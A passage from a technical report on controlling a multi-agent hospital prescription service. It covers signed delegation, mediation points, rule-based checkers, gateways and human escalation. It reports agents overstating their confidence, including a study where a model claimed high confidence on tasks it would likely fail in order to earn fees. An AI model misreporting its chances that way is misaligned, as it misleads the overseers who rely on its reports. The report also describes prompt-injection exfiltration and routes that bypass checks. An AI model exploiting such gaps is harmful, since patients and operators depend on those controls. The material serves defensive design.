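Each request also carries a sequence number, which stops an attacker from recording a valid order and resending it. The pharmacy system signs its reply, so the order writer can verify the result. The coordinator and the order writer would exchange signed messages in the same way.

Delegations also need signatures. In *SentinelAgent* (2026), a design for US federal agencies, every delegation contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it, and the chain must begin with a human user. Without those links, a compromised coordinator might take a genuine delegation from a pharmacist who is allowed to renew opioid prescriptions and attach it to a colleague's request.

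Rajagopalan and Rao report that their system blocked every attack in 174 test cases and never blocked a legitimate operation. Those cases cover only 11 attack patterns in 18 explicit variants, and the total includes repeats across different agent frameworks. The system also stopped their re-creations of attacks on OpenAI's Atlas browser and on a GitHub server that gives agents access to tools. Creating or verifying a signature took about a tenth of a millisecond. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, and no one outside the project appears to have tested the system.

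*AIP* (2026), another protocol for signed delegation, rejected all 600 attacks across six categories in its own tests. This is not surprising, since a mathematical check detects forged signatures without relying on a model's judgment. The results provide little evidence about attacks on the parts of a design that are assumed to be secure.

For Rajagopalan and Rao, those parts include the key registry and the policy store. An attacker who can replace the order writer's public key in the registry can sign orders in its name. Rajagopalan and Rao also assume that the checking code runs correctly, although by default it sits in the same process as the application, an arrangement that *AgentKernel* criticised in Microsoft's toolkit. They reply that the receiving side makes its own checks, so a corrupted agent gains no new authority there. The system treats a missing policy as imposing no restrictions,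 which is riskier than it looks. A hospital should instead reject any request whose policy is missing.

### Delegation between organisations

Inside the hospital, one registry can hold every key, but that no longer works if the order writer sends renewals to an agent at an outside pharmacy chain, which has its own credentials and rules. King and colleagues call each area of common rules a trust domain and propose a gateway at each border to authenticate the other side, verify the delegation chain and apply local policy. Besides sharing a communication protocol, the two organisations must also agree on who may issue credentials, what a permission allows and how to withdraw it.

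The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on parts of this. Most of the work builds on OAuth, the standard that lets one service use another through a limited access token instead of a password. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) is the most advanced document. Under it, the hospital's authorisation server would exchange the order writer's token for a signed grant. The order writer would present the grant to the pharmacy chain's authorisation server and receive a token that works there. The IETF's steering group has approved the document, according to *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (Duende Software, 2026). On 21 August 2026 it was waiting for final editing before publication as a proposed standard.

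Guidance specifically for agents is less settled. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes staff of AWS, OpenAI and Okta, explains how to apply existing standards to agents without inventing new ones. An IETF working group adopted the draft and had replaced it with its own version by 9 September 2026. The framework by King and colleagues was a first draft due to expire on 16 September 2026, since such drafts lapse after six months unless updated.

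Passing an agent's identity from one system to another does not prove that its authority narrowed along the way. OAuth can record that agent A delegated to agent B, which delegated to agent C. But Tallam points out that OAuth's token exchange does not require permissions to narrow with each delegation, so an agent may receive broader permissions than an intermediary held. *OAuth Delegation Chain* (2026), an individual proposal submitted to the IETF in June, also finds that existing mechanisms leave gaps for agents.

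*AI Identity* (2026) gives two reasons why attenuation is hard to enforce. No widely deployed token carries a delegation chain that a receiver can verify cryptographically, and organisations have no common vocabulary for permissions. The hospital might call a permission "renew ordinary drugs" while the pharmacy chain calls its nearest equivalent "write prescriptions". Software cannot determine that the second is broader unless somebody has written down how the two correspond.

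Privacy is a further complication, because the pharmacy chain needs proof that an authorised pharmacist started the delegation but may not need the name of every agent inside the hospital. WorkOS's *AI agents and the multi-hop delegation problem* describes a draft with two versions, one that leaves the delegation chain readable and one that lets each participant prove its authorisation without revealing the rest.

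Today's agent protocols cover less. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to one another. Zhou and Zhang find that both standardise endpoint authentication but offer only coarse permissions. MCP's July 2026 release requires software to check which authorisation server issued a response. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, this prevents attacks that mix up one server with another. An MCP extension, *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, lets an organisation decide centrally which servers its staff may connect to, instead of leaving each employee to approve them. That would help the hospital keep its register accurate, but it would not limit the authority one agent passes to the next.

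Payment protocols address a smaller problem. According to *Provable Authority*, Google's Agent Payments Protocol records a user's authorisation as a signed mandate tied to the contents of one transaction, so a merchant cannot reuse it for a different purchase. The hospital could similarly sign an authority for one drug, one patient and one dose.

### Valid authority and wide permissions

A signature, like a permission check, does not catch a bad decision by an authorised agent. Rajagopalan and Rao give an example in which a poisoned document leads a model to request a file of passwords. The request carries a valid signature, but a rule that denies access to files of that kind blocks it.

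The intersection likewise depends on the permissions that people put into it. It guarantees that the order writer never exceeds the pharmacist's authority, but that authority covers thousands of patients. A hidden instruction in one patient's chart could make the order writer renew a drug for another patient, and every permission set in the chain would allow it. This is the confused deputy problem on a smaller scale. Under capability theory, the order writer should instead hold a token for one named prescription. Tallam's model can express this, since each permission specifies a resource, an operation and any conditions, but the hospital has to define the permissions that narrowly.

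If the hospital holds 40,000 charts and the service handles 1,200 requests a day, the record reader needs at most 3 per cent of the charts on any day. It is still tempting to grant access to all 40,000, because that is far easier to set up and never causes a failed request. Tallam notes that connectors, the software links between agents and other systems, typically grant such broad access, for example to a whole mailbox when the task concerns one conversation.

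A deeper difficulty, according to Zhou and Zhang, is that an agent chooses its own route to a goal. Their example is an assistant that prepares a report from confidential records. It can process the records locally or send them to a hosted service, and sending them discloses the data to another organisation. A grant of authority that covers both routes permits the disclosure even if the assistant works locally. They therefore recommend testing which unauthorised effects an agent could still cause, as well as checking what it did.

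Some systems choose permissions to fit the task. MiniScope selects permissions that cover the agent's proposed plan, and another system issues tokens whose scope matches the task description. This should reduce unused access, but it may mean that a model chooses the permissions. Cryptography can then stop later agents from widening the grant, but it doesn't correct a poor initial choice.

Narrow permissions also interrupt legitimate work. The record reader might open the one chart named in a request and find that it refers to a specialist's letter stored elsewhere. If that happened in 5 per cent of requests and a pharmacist took two minutes to approve each extension, the 60 extensions would take up two of the 18 hours available for review each day. The hospital could avoid most of these approvals by including linked letters for the same patient in the original grant. The grant would then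 be wider than one chart but still far narrower than 40,000 charts.

At each expiry date in the register, the owner can compare the permissions an agent holds with the ones it has used. But disuse alone is a poor reason to remove a permission. For example, the coordinator may go months without cancelling an order and then need to cancel 25 quickly.

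## Checking actions before they take effect

Permissions limit what an agent can do, but a drug order with the wrong dose needs the same permission as one with the right dose. Software therefore also has to check each action. How much harm a check can prevent depends on when it runs and what information it has about earlier steps.

### Following one order

Tallam identifies seven mediation points, where software outside an agent can examine what the agent is doing and step in. Suppose a patient asks for another month of a 10 mg blood-pressure tablet. The request passes through these points:

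| Mediation point | What happens | What software can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan formation | The coordinator plans to read the chart, check for interactions, enter the order and tell the patient | Whether the whole plan fits a renewal |
| 2. Context retrieval | The record reader asks for the medication list and test results | Whether the search covers only this patient and the records the task needs |
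| 3. Tool selection | The order writer chooses the renewal tool | Whether this agent may use that tool for this task |
| 4. Argument generation | The order writer fills in the drug, dose and quantity | Whether the dose matches the current prescription |
| 5. Action commit | The order is about to enter the pharmacy system | Whether the earlier approvals still hold |
| 6. Output return | The pharmacy system replies | Whether the reply concerns the right patient and is safe to pass to the agent |
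| 7. Audit emission | The control plane seals its record of the order | Whether the record is complete |

Each tool call goes through its own version of this sequence. The table combines several calls to show the order from start to finish.

Action commit is the last point where software can stop an order without undoing anything. Plan formation is the earliest point and gives the widest view. A check there can reject a bad plan before any step runs, but few agent frameworks let outside software inspect the plan. Nearly all let it inspect the tool call, which coincides with action commit. Tallam assumes a check at all seven points but concedes that checking only at action commit would provide only a fraction of the protection.

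For the prescription service, the loss would be smaller than "one point out of seven" suggests. Reading a chart, entering an order and sending a message are all tool calls, so a check at action commit can examine each one and its details. It would miss the plan, so it might let four steps run before refusing the fifth. It would also miss anything an agent learns without a tool call, such as notes the framework loads automatically from the agent's memory.

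### One decision, enforced in four places

Tallam's architecture has five planes. The reasoning plane makes the decision, and the network, identity, endpoint and data planes enforce it. Despite its name, the reasoning plane is separate from the agent's own reasoning. It takes into account the delegation chain and the effective authority that results, the agent's plan, the current session and earlier decisions. For a proposed action *a*, it produces:

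D(a) = ⟨o, P_net, P_id, P_ep, P_data, e⟩

Here *o* is the outcome, each P is an instruction to one of the enforcing planes, and *e* is the evidence record. If the reasoning plane allows the blood-pressure renewal, the network plane opens a connection to the pharmacy system and nowhere else. The identity plane issues a short-lived credential with only the permissions this order needs. The endpoint plane confirms that the order writer's server meets the hospital's security requirements, and the data plane limits access to this patient's records. (This is a different use of "data plane" from the one in networking.)

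Most large organisations already have firewalls, identity providers, device checks and data controls, but each usually makes its own decision from partial information. The firewall checks whether the connection is permitted, and the identity provider checks whether the account is valid. All four could approve an order that the pharmacist had no authority to delegate. The reasoning plane avoids this by making a single decision based on the full delegation chain.

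However, this design also makes the reasoning plane a single target for attackers. Because the same inputs always produce the same decision, an auditor could rerun past decisions and find any that don't match. That would reveal the attack, but perhaps only after the pharmacy had handed out the drugs.

Enforcement also takes time. Tallam estimates that the network plane needs less than a millisecond and the identity plane tens of milliseconds, while a live check of a server can take hundreds of milliseconds and classifying individual records can take seconds. An organisation can therefore choose which planes must confirm before an action goes ahead. The others may finish afterwards, and the software reverses the action if one of them fails. This could work for an order that sits in the pharmacy's queue for an hour, but not for a text message, because it can't be unsent.

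If a plane that must confirm an action is unavailable or reports a failure, the action does not proceed. Engineers call this failing closed. It is the right default for drug orders, but it means that every added component can stop the service. If each of the five planes worked 99.9 per cent of the time and they failed independently, about six of the 1,200 daily orders would arrive while at least one plane was down. A one-hour outage would delay 150 orders. Most renewals can wait an hour, but a patient who has run out of insulin may not be able to. The hospital should let pharmacists enter urgent orders themselves, under their own accounts, so that nobody is tempted to switch the checks off.

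### Six outcomes

Most authorisation software either allows a request or denies it. Tallam adds six ways to intervene:

| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Suspend the agent until a condition is resolved | Hold an order while the software rechecks a pharmacist's permission |
| Escalate | Send the decision to a person or another higher authority and wait | Ask a pharmacist about an order that triggered an interaction warning |
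| Narrow | Let the agent continue with fewer permissions | Give the record reader the medication list instead of the whole chart |
| Modify | Change the proposed action before it takes effect | Replace a patient's full name with a reference number in a message to an outside service |
| Defer | Let the action proceed only if a condition holds by a deadline | Wait until noon for a kidney test result that the dose depends on |
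| Roll back | Return to an earlier state and reverse what has already happened | Cancel an order after the pharmacy's reply shows that it is a duplicate |

If no intervention is needed, the action simply goes ahead. Tallam treats a refusal as a pause that never ends.

Pausing and deferring differ in what happens when time runs out. Under Tallam's definitions, a paused agent resumes when the pause reaches its optional time limit, whereas a deferred action that misses its deadline needs a new decision. A hospital that put a ten-minute limit on a pause could therefore release a drug order before anyone had resolved the problem. It should defer such orders or pause them without a time limit.

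Modifying an agent's action also needs care, because the agent continues as if it had proposed the changed version itself. This is harmless when software removes a name from a message. But if software "corrected" a dose from 100 mg to 10 mg, the order would look normal, and people might not ask why the agent had proposed 100 mg. The hospital should limit automatic changes to privacy and formatting, and send a suspicious dose to a pharmacist.

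### Rules that remember earlier steps

The record reader is allowed to open psychiatric notes because some psychiatric drugs interact with other medicines. The messenger is allowed to write to relatives because some patients ask a son or daughter to collect their tablets. But the service must not open a patient's psychiatric note and then write to that patient's relative. Checks on single calls would miss this sequence, as they would any leak in which one call reads private data and a later call sends it.

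A rule that catches the sequence has two parts:

1. When any agent working on request R asks for a psychiatric note, add the label "psychiatric" to R before releasing the note.
2. When any agent working on R tries to send information, refuse if R has that label and the recipient is neither the patient nor a member of the patient's care team.

The second part can also be written:

refuse send(q, R) if psychiatric ∈ L(R) and q ∉ C(R)

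L(R) is the set of labels on the request, q is the recipient, and C(R) contains the patient and the care team. In the first part, the software must add the label before it releases the note. Otherwise, a message sent a moment later could get past the check.

In a similar case, Tallam narrows an agent's permissions once it has read confidential material, so that it cannot send anything outside for the rest of the session. With two agents, narrowing the record reader's permissions would not be enough, because the coordinator grants the messenger its authority separately. The label is therefore attached to the request that both agents are working on.

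The rule also has to cover every way of sending information. Tallam gives the example of a company that requires approval for external email but forgets that a calendar invitation also carries details to outsiders. Similarly, a rule that named only the text-message tool would not cover a letter or an appointment notice.

Labels also have to remain after the request ends. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) proposes a design called Trinity that attaches labels to retrieved documents, tool outputs and anything an agent stores in memory. The labels run from "untrusted" through "internal" to "confidential". Software blocks information from moving to a less trusted destination unless someone has authorised an explicit, logged step called declassification. If the record reader saved a summary of the psychiatric note for next month's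 renewal, the summary would keep its label. Otherwise, next month's request would start with no labels and the rule would not apply.

A rule like this will also stop harmless messages. It blocks every message to a relative when the request involves a psychiatric note, even "Your mother's prescription is ready", which reveals nothing from the note. Bhattarai and Vu call this problem over-tainting and rely on declassification to relieve it. The hospital could approve one fixed message for relatives that leaves out the drug's name, since a word like "lithium" could reveal a diagnosis. It could also stop the record reader from opening psychiatric notes when the renewal doesn't require them, which would prevent many of the blocks and protect privacy better.

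### A central gateway or a check beside each agent

One way to enforce such rules is to send every outside action through a central gateway. *AAGATE* (Huang, Lambros and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software in isolated containers across many machines. To act, an agent places a request in a queue. The gateway checks the request against lists of permitted actions and limits on how often they may happen, and carries it out if it passes. It then logs the request and the response. The network blocks every other outbound connection, and a supervising component looks for attempts to bypass the gateway and isolates the agents responsible.

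The alternative is a sidecar, a separate program that runs beside each agent and intercepts its actions. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) proposes one sidecar per agent. A central control plane writes and distributes the rules but takes no part in individual decisions. Each sidecar checks its agent's tool calls, memory operations and messages to other agents.

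A gateway makes the psychiatric rule simple to enforce because the request for the note and the message to the relative both pass through it. Staff also have only one set of rules to update. With sidecars, the request for the note passes through the record reader's sidecar and the message passes through the messenger's. Either the label has to travel with the information between agents, or both sidecars have to read from a shared store, which brings back a central component. A sidecar that misses an update will keep applying the old rule.

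The main argument against a gateway is that all five agents stop if it fails, whereas a failed sidecar stops only its own agent. This is an advantage for a company with hundreds of unrelated agents, but a smaller one for the prescription service, where every renewal needs all five agents and none would go through if the order writer's sidecar failed.

A gateway can also become a bottleneck. The service makes 6,000 tool calls in eight hours, or one every 4.8 seconds on average. A gateway that handled one call at a time and took 50 milliseconds for each would be busy about 1 per cent of the time. If it used a model that took two seconds to judge each call, it would be busy 42 per cent of the time, and calls that arrived while it was busy would have to wait. Sidecars divide this work and avoid a trip across the network for each decision.

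The hospital can use both a gateway and sidecars. AAGATE also uses sidecars, to authenticate its components to one another and restrict the traffic between them. For five agents at one site, it would be sensible to use a gateway for outside actions and sidecars for internal messages, with a second copy of the gateway in case the first fails. Neither paper includes performance data to support a firmer choice. AAGATE has an open-source prototype, which Huang and colleagues illustrate with screenshots. Tran and colleagues present a reference design for further research.

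### Fixed rules or a model's judgment

A check can apply fixed rules, ask a model to judge what an action means, or do both. Bhattarai and Vu argue that only fixed rules outside the model can guarantee that a forbidden action will not happen. A language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as a single stream of text. Training can help the model tell them apart, but an attacker can write a document that looks like an instruction, and nothing in the text proves where it came from. A second model that guards the first has the same weakness if it reads the same text. Bhattarai and Vu present this argument as a theorem with a short proof sketch. The theorem shows that a learned filter can fail, but not how often.

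Trinity therefore treats the model as untrusted. The model can only propose actions from a fixed list, and a checker that contains no language model applies a function:

σ : A × T × Context → {allow, deny}

A is the list of action types, T describes the parameters each type may take, and Context includes the user's identity, the session and the labels on the information involved. If the checker allows the action, other trusted software turns it into a tool call. Trinity also separates the component that reads untrusted documents from the one that carries out actions. In the hospital, the order writer would receive a drug name and a dose, but never the text of an outside letter.

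If a prompt injection leads the model to propose emailing a secret key to a stranger, the checker blocks the email because the key is labeled "confidential". This guarantee holds only if the labels and rules are right and the action goes through the checker. Some of the example rules also need to take more of the agent's history into account. One rule requires a user's confirmation before an agent whose most recent input was untrusted can read confidential data. A hospital should apply that rule to every input since the request began, not just the latest.

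Bhattarai and Vu propose limits on how much their design should slow or obstruct agents, but have not measured whether it meets them. The checker should take less than 50 milliseconds in the median case, and handling labels should add less than 25 milliseconds. The design should wrongly block less than 5 per cent of legitimate work and reduce the agents' success rate by less than 10 per cent. If 5 per cent of the service's 6,000 daily tool calls were wrongly blocked, pharmacists would have 300 false blocks to review. At two minutes each, these would take up ten of their 18 hours of review time.

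CaMeL, a related design, prevents untrusted data from changing the course of an agent's program and restricts where data may go. According to Tallam, it completed 77 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system. That is a modest loss for a guarantee against a whole class of attack, but the result may not carry over to prescriptions, which the benchmark does not cover.

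Tran and colleagues point out that fixed rules can stop an agent from contacting an unapproved recipient, but not from telling an approved one too much in free text. For example, an agent may be allowed to contact both a health app and a restaurant booking service, but it should not give the restaurant medical details that belong in the health app. Whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the sender, the recipient, the person concerned, the type of information and the terms on which it was shared.

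Their sidecars therefore contain a rule engine and a semantic engine. A classifier sends clear-cut requests to the rule engine and ambiguous ones to the semantic engine. The semantic engine assesses an action's meaning and context, including the sensitivity of the data, the agent's role, the user's intent and recent actions. It can then allow the request, deny it, change it or send it to a person. For example, it might detect that a message to one patient mentions another patient's test result, an error that a list of approved recipients would not catch.

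This flexibility makes the check slower and less predictable. Tran and colleagues also warn that an attacker could manipulate the context an agent supplies so that the semantic engine approves a forbidden action. The classifier is another weak point because it can send a request to the wrong engine. It would be safer to run the fixed rules on every request and use the model only to add restrictions. An attacker who manipulated the model then couldn't get approval for anything the fixed rules forbid. The hospital would still have to handle legitimate requests that the model wrongly blocks.

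AAGATE also combines fixed rules with model checks for problems such as leaked personal information, and a separate model reviews the plans of high-risk agents. More unusually, a language model translates regulations and company policies into rules that software can execute. A mistranslation would affect every action in the same way. Someone who understands the original policy should review each translated rule before it takes effect, just as the chief pharmacist has to approve the definition of a change of dose.

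### Routes that miss the check

A check protects only the routes that pass through it, so Anderson required the reference monitor to be "always invoked". Security engineers call this principle complete mediation. Tran and colleagues draw the same lesson from Ethane, a 2007 design for company networks.

*Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in the Model Context Protocol. The application that runs the model intercepts each tool request and gets approval from the user or a policy before passing it on. Human approval is the main defence, and often the only one. This check covers only requests that go through that application. If another department connects its own agent application to the same pharmacy system, that application needs a check too.

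The pharmacy system may also accept orders by other routes, such as an overnight file import or a screen for support staff. A gateway in front of the usual interface would not check those orders. The hospital could block the agents' servers from connecting to anything except the gateway, as AAGATE does. It could also have the pharmacy system reject any agent's order that lacks a signed decision from the control plane. This second check would cover every route, but the vendor might have to change the software.

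The sidecars that Tran and colleagues propose inspect what agents send but not what they receive. Incoming material is harder to check because the sidecar would depend on information from the sender, who may hide or falsify it. No check inside the hospital can control what an outside service does with the data it receives. Agents that create other agents while they work are also a problem because each new agent needs a check before its first action.

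Staff can often detect a gap in checking by comparing records. If the pharmacy system received 1,200 orders from agents but the control plane allowed only 1,188, 12 orders arrived without a check. The comparison has to start with the pharmacy's list, because the control plane has no record of orders that bypassed it. A sudden fall in checked calls is another warning sign. If the service still handles 1,200 requests a day but checked calls drop from 6,000 to 4,800 after an update, one of the five calls in each request has probably stopped passing through the gateway.

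If the network repeatedly stops an agent from connecting directly to the pharmacy, the block is working, but staff still need to find out why the agent keeps trying. They also need to investigate any credential that the control plane never issued, because it suggests that an agent can get access without going through the control plane.

If a rule never blocks anything, perhaps nobody has broken it or the software never applies it. The hospital can find out by creating a record for a fictitious patient with a psychiatric note and a relative whose listed phone number is really the pharmacy's. If the pharmacy receives a message meant for the relative, the rule isn't working.

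## Choosing which actions go to a person

Fixed rules can decide most of the prescription service's 6,000 daily tool calls, but the software has to escalate some to a person. The hospital has to choose which ones should use the pharmacists' 18 hours of daily review time and make sure each reaches someone who can decide it.

### Five reasons to escalate

In a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, leave low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules. They keep human review for actions that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low-confidence. If external effects count towards severity and legal duty joins the list, there are five criteria:

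| Criterion | What the hospital asks | A renewal that qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How much harm could a mistake do? | Methotrexate, which can kill if a patient takes a weekly dose every day |
| Reversibility | Could staff undo the action in time? | An order that a courier will collect in ten minutes |
| Uncertainty | Is information missing or contradictory? | A drug whose dose depends on a kidney test from two years ago |
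| Novelty | Has the service handled a case like this before? | The first renewal of a newly licensed drug |
| Legal duty | Does a law or professional rule require a person to decide? | A controlled drug, where the rules reserve the decision for a pharmacist |

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls reversibility the most important criterion because a mistake that can be undone takes only time and effort to fix. If staff find a wrong order in the pharmacy's queue, they lose a few minutes cancelling it. *Think Before You Act* (2026) goes further and sends every irreversible action to a person, even one that seems to comply with the rules. That rule would be too broad for the hospital. Text messages can't be unsent, so the pharmacists would have to approve all 1,200 a day.

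*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) avoids this by classifying actions according to both reversibility and impact. It also recommends first applying rules that forbid actions, then rules that allow them, and sending whatever is left to a person. This order covers some novel cases, because an unforeseen action that matches neither set of rules goes to a person. If the hospital listed only the actions that need approval, the same action would proceed without it.

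Sometimes each call looks routine and only the overall pattern is unusual. In *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), the software that coordinates the agents can request a review when their behaviour is odd or costs are mounting. *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents to contact people, adds a trigger for when an agent is stuck in a loop.

The law can require a person to decide on an action even when it looks harmless, but someone must first interpret what the law requires. In *SARC*, Besanson (2026) turns Article 14 of the EU AI Act into a rule that holds any purchase order of €50,000 or more for up to 600 seconds and denies it if nobody answers in that time. Article 14 specifies neither the amount nor the time limit, so the company chooses both with legal advice.

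Designers often join such criteria with "or". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, escalates an action if its estimated chance of success is too low, it is irreversible or it costs more than a set limit. Each added criterion lengthens the queue. If each of the five criteria independently flagged 6 per cent of the 1,200 daily orders, together they would flag about 319.

### An agent's stated confidence

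An agent's stated confidence is an easy measure of uncertainty to collect, but agents tend to overrate their work. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave coding agents 100 programming tasks. A second agent built on the same model then inspected each solution and estimated the chance that it worked.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
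|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The agents' estimates barely separated working solutions from failed ones. In a random pair of one working and one failed solution, the working one would get the higher estimate only 51 to 58 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A higher threshold would help if the agents had exaggerated every estimate by the same amount, but it would not fix this problem.

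A rule that sent only solutions rated below 70 per cent to a person would have let 72 per cent of the failures through. Telling the second agent to look for bugs reduced that to 45 per cent. Stronger models released since then may rate their own work differently.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found overconfidence and suggests that an agent already committed to an action tends to justify it. The paper's scores were useful for ranking actions, but not as probabilities.

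Incentives can make an agent's reported confidence even less reliable. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) had a language model play an agent that earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task. They told the model its true chance of success, so it had no reason to misjudge its chances. It still claimed high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it would probably fail. Their mathematical model suggests that honesty is unstable in this game because a user who takes every report to be honest will blame bad luck when the agent fails after a confident report, so the agent can exaggerate without harming its reputation. The order writer earns no fees, but a developer who tuned it to finish renewals without interruption could create a similar incentive.

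Training may help agents predict their own failures. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent for matching its stated confidence to the outcome, which made the confidence useful for spotting tasks it was likely to fail. The positive results came mainly from a small model in two text-based environments. They are weaker evidence that the agent could tell which attempts at the same task would fail.

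The hospital can therefore let low confidence trigger a review, but it shouldn't let high confidence cancel one. It can also measure some kinds of uncertainty without asking the agent. Ordinary software can check the date of a kidney test or detect that two records give different doses.

### A shared oversight service

In many systems, each application contains its own approval steps. Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, argue that this leads teams to duplicate logic, apply different thresholds, and scatter the records of human decisions. They propose moving oversight into a shared service that every agent can use, much as companies once moved data out of individual programs and into databases.

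The service settles when to ask, whom to ask, what kind of response it needs and where to send the question. Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, has just started an antibiotic that can strengthen its effect. The interaction checker raises a warning about the warfarin renewal, and the request then goes through these steps:

1. The order writer sends the service the proposed order and the warning. It includes a rubric, a set of criteria for deciding whether to approve, reject or defer the action, and whether a person has to decide.
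2. The service applies the rubric. It can answer a simple case automatically, but this one needs a person.
3. The service looks up who currently holds the right role, such as duty pharmacist. The request is tied to the role, so it doesn't depend on a named person being at work.
4. It asks for a particular kind of response. Here the pharmacist has to approve or reject the order. In other cases, a person might supply missing information or simply monitor the work.
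5. It chooses a channel. An urgent question could go to the pharmacist's phone, and a routine one to a dashboard or email.
6. The order writer either checks back until the decision is ready or receives it automatically at an address it supplied. The reply states whether a person or software decided.

The design gives the agent a lot of influence over its own review, because the agent has to request the review and may supply both the facts and the criteria. If the order writer misread the patient's chart, the pharmacist could receive the same misreading. The design also allows a safer arrangement, in which the gateway requests the review and the service fetches the facts from the hospital's systems.

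Cheng and Cheng report no evaluation of the service, including its speed, the number of requests it can handle or the quality of the decisions. They also don't explain what happens if a reviewer doesn't answer or if several agents ask about the same action, so the hospital has to use other designs for those cases.

### Waiting for an answer

A request may wait for minutes or hours, so the software has to store it. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) saves the proposed call and its details as a snapshot. The agent can work on other tasks and later resume from the same point, so the order writer doesn't have to stop all renewals because of one warfarin question. The snapshot also keeps the details from changing between the question and the answer.

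The pharmacist may want to do more than approve or reject the order. In Tallam's architecture, the pharmacist can reply with any of the six interventions, such as deferring the warfarin renewal until a new blood test result arrives.

Every request also needs a deadline and a rule for what happens if no one answers by then. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) warns that software must not silently fill in an approval, after observing a placeholder error of this kind. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) lets the organisation choose whether to end the action or keep holding it. Besanson and Singapore's framework both require a denial if no reviewer can answer in time.

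Denial protects the patient from a bad order but not from a missed dose. A patient with one day of insulin left needs somebody to notice the delay. The hospital could keep the order on hold and pass the question down a list of people, for example to a second pharmacist after 10 minutes and the chief pharmacist after 20. Each person on the list must have the authority to make the decision, so a pharmacist who can't renew controlled drugs shouldn't be on the list for those orders. If nobody on the list answers, the service should alert the ward or clinic looking after the patient.

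An approval can also become outdated, for example if a doctor stops the warfarin while the question is waiting for an answer. In *Faramesh* (2026), the software records the person's decision, then checks an approved action against the rules again before it can go ahead. *DelegateEval* (2026) also calls for another check if someone withdraws authority after the agent proposes an action but before the system submits it.

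### Two agents, one question

In a multi-agent system, two agents may escalate the same order for different reasons. The interaction checker might escalate it because of the antibiotic, and the order writer because of a change of dose. If the requests reached different pharmacists, one might approve the order without knowing about the other problem. Or both might approve it, and the patient could receive two supplies.

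*DelegateEval* addresses a related problem, in which an agent retries a request after a network failure. It compares the task's identifier, the details of the action and any existing receipts to avoid carrying out the action twice. The hospital could extend this to several agents by giving each proposed renewal one identifier, based on the patient, the drug and the supply period. The hospital's own software should create the identifier, since weak models sometimes send blank or duplicate ones, according to *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions for the software that runs agents.

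The service can then combine matching requests into one case that lists every reason for concern. If the requests propose different doses, it should show the conflict instead of choosing a dose. The pharmacist's approval should apply to only one order. A rejection should also cover later requests for the same renewal, unless the facts have changed, so that an agent can't keep asking until it finds a pharmacist who approves.

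Combining requests also saves time. If 60 orders a day each produced an unnecessary second request that took three minutes to review, the duplicates would take three of the pharmacists' 18 hours.

### Can more review make a system less safe?

Sending more actions to people leaves them less attention for each one. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) explores this problem with 125 possible actions by a coding agent, such as deleting files or deploying software. He labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block, and deliberately included many hard cases.

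To see whether others would agree, he had a language model label the actions in three roles: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and a strict compliance reviewer. Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45, which shows how much a risk label can depend on who assigns it. The reviewers were simulated, so the score doesn't measure how often real people would agree.

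Turan then simulated the effect of sending different shares of the actions to a person. Software gave each action a risk score, let the low-scoring ones through and escalated the rest. He did not measure reviewer fatigue. He assumed that a reviewer's accuracy would fall according to this formula:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here r is the chance of catching a dangerous action, ℓ is its place in the sequence of reviews and C is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. With a capacity of 25, the simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25. The chance falls to 90 per cent at the 30th review and 50 per cent at the 50th, and it stays at 20 per cent from the 65th onwards. The results were:

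| Capacity before fatigue | Share escalated with the fewest misses | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, the miss rate falls and then rises as the share of escalated actions grows. If the software escalates very few actions, dangerous ones go ahead unseen. Escalating more of them to a fresh reviewer reduces the misses, but once the reviewer starts to tire, every extra review makes later ones less accurate. For example, if the reviewer checks a harmless action before ten dangerous ones while accuracy is falling, each of the ten becomes 2 percentage points more likely to slip through, which adds 0.2 expected misses without catching anything. The miss rate starts to rise when this loss of accuracy outweighs the benefit of showing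 a person more dangerous actions.

The U-shape therefore follows from assuming that reviewers' accuracy falls steeply enough with workload. If reviewers stayed equally accurate all day, escalating everything would give the fewest misses. The formula also leaves out the mistakes real reviewers make when fresh and any recovery they may have after a break.

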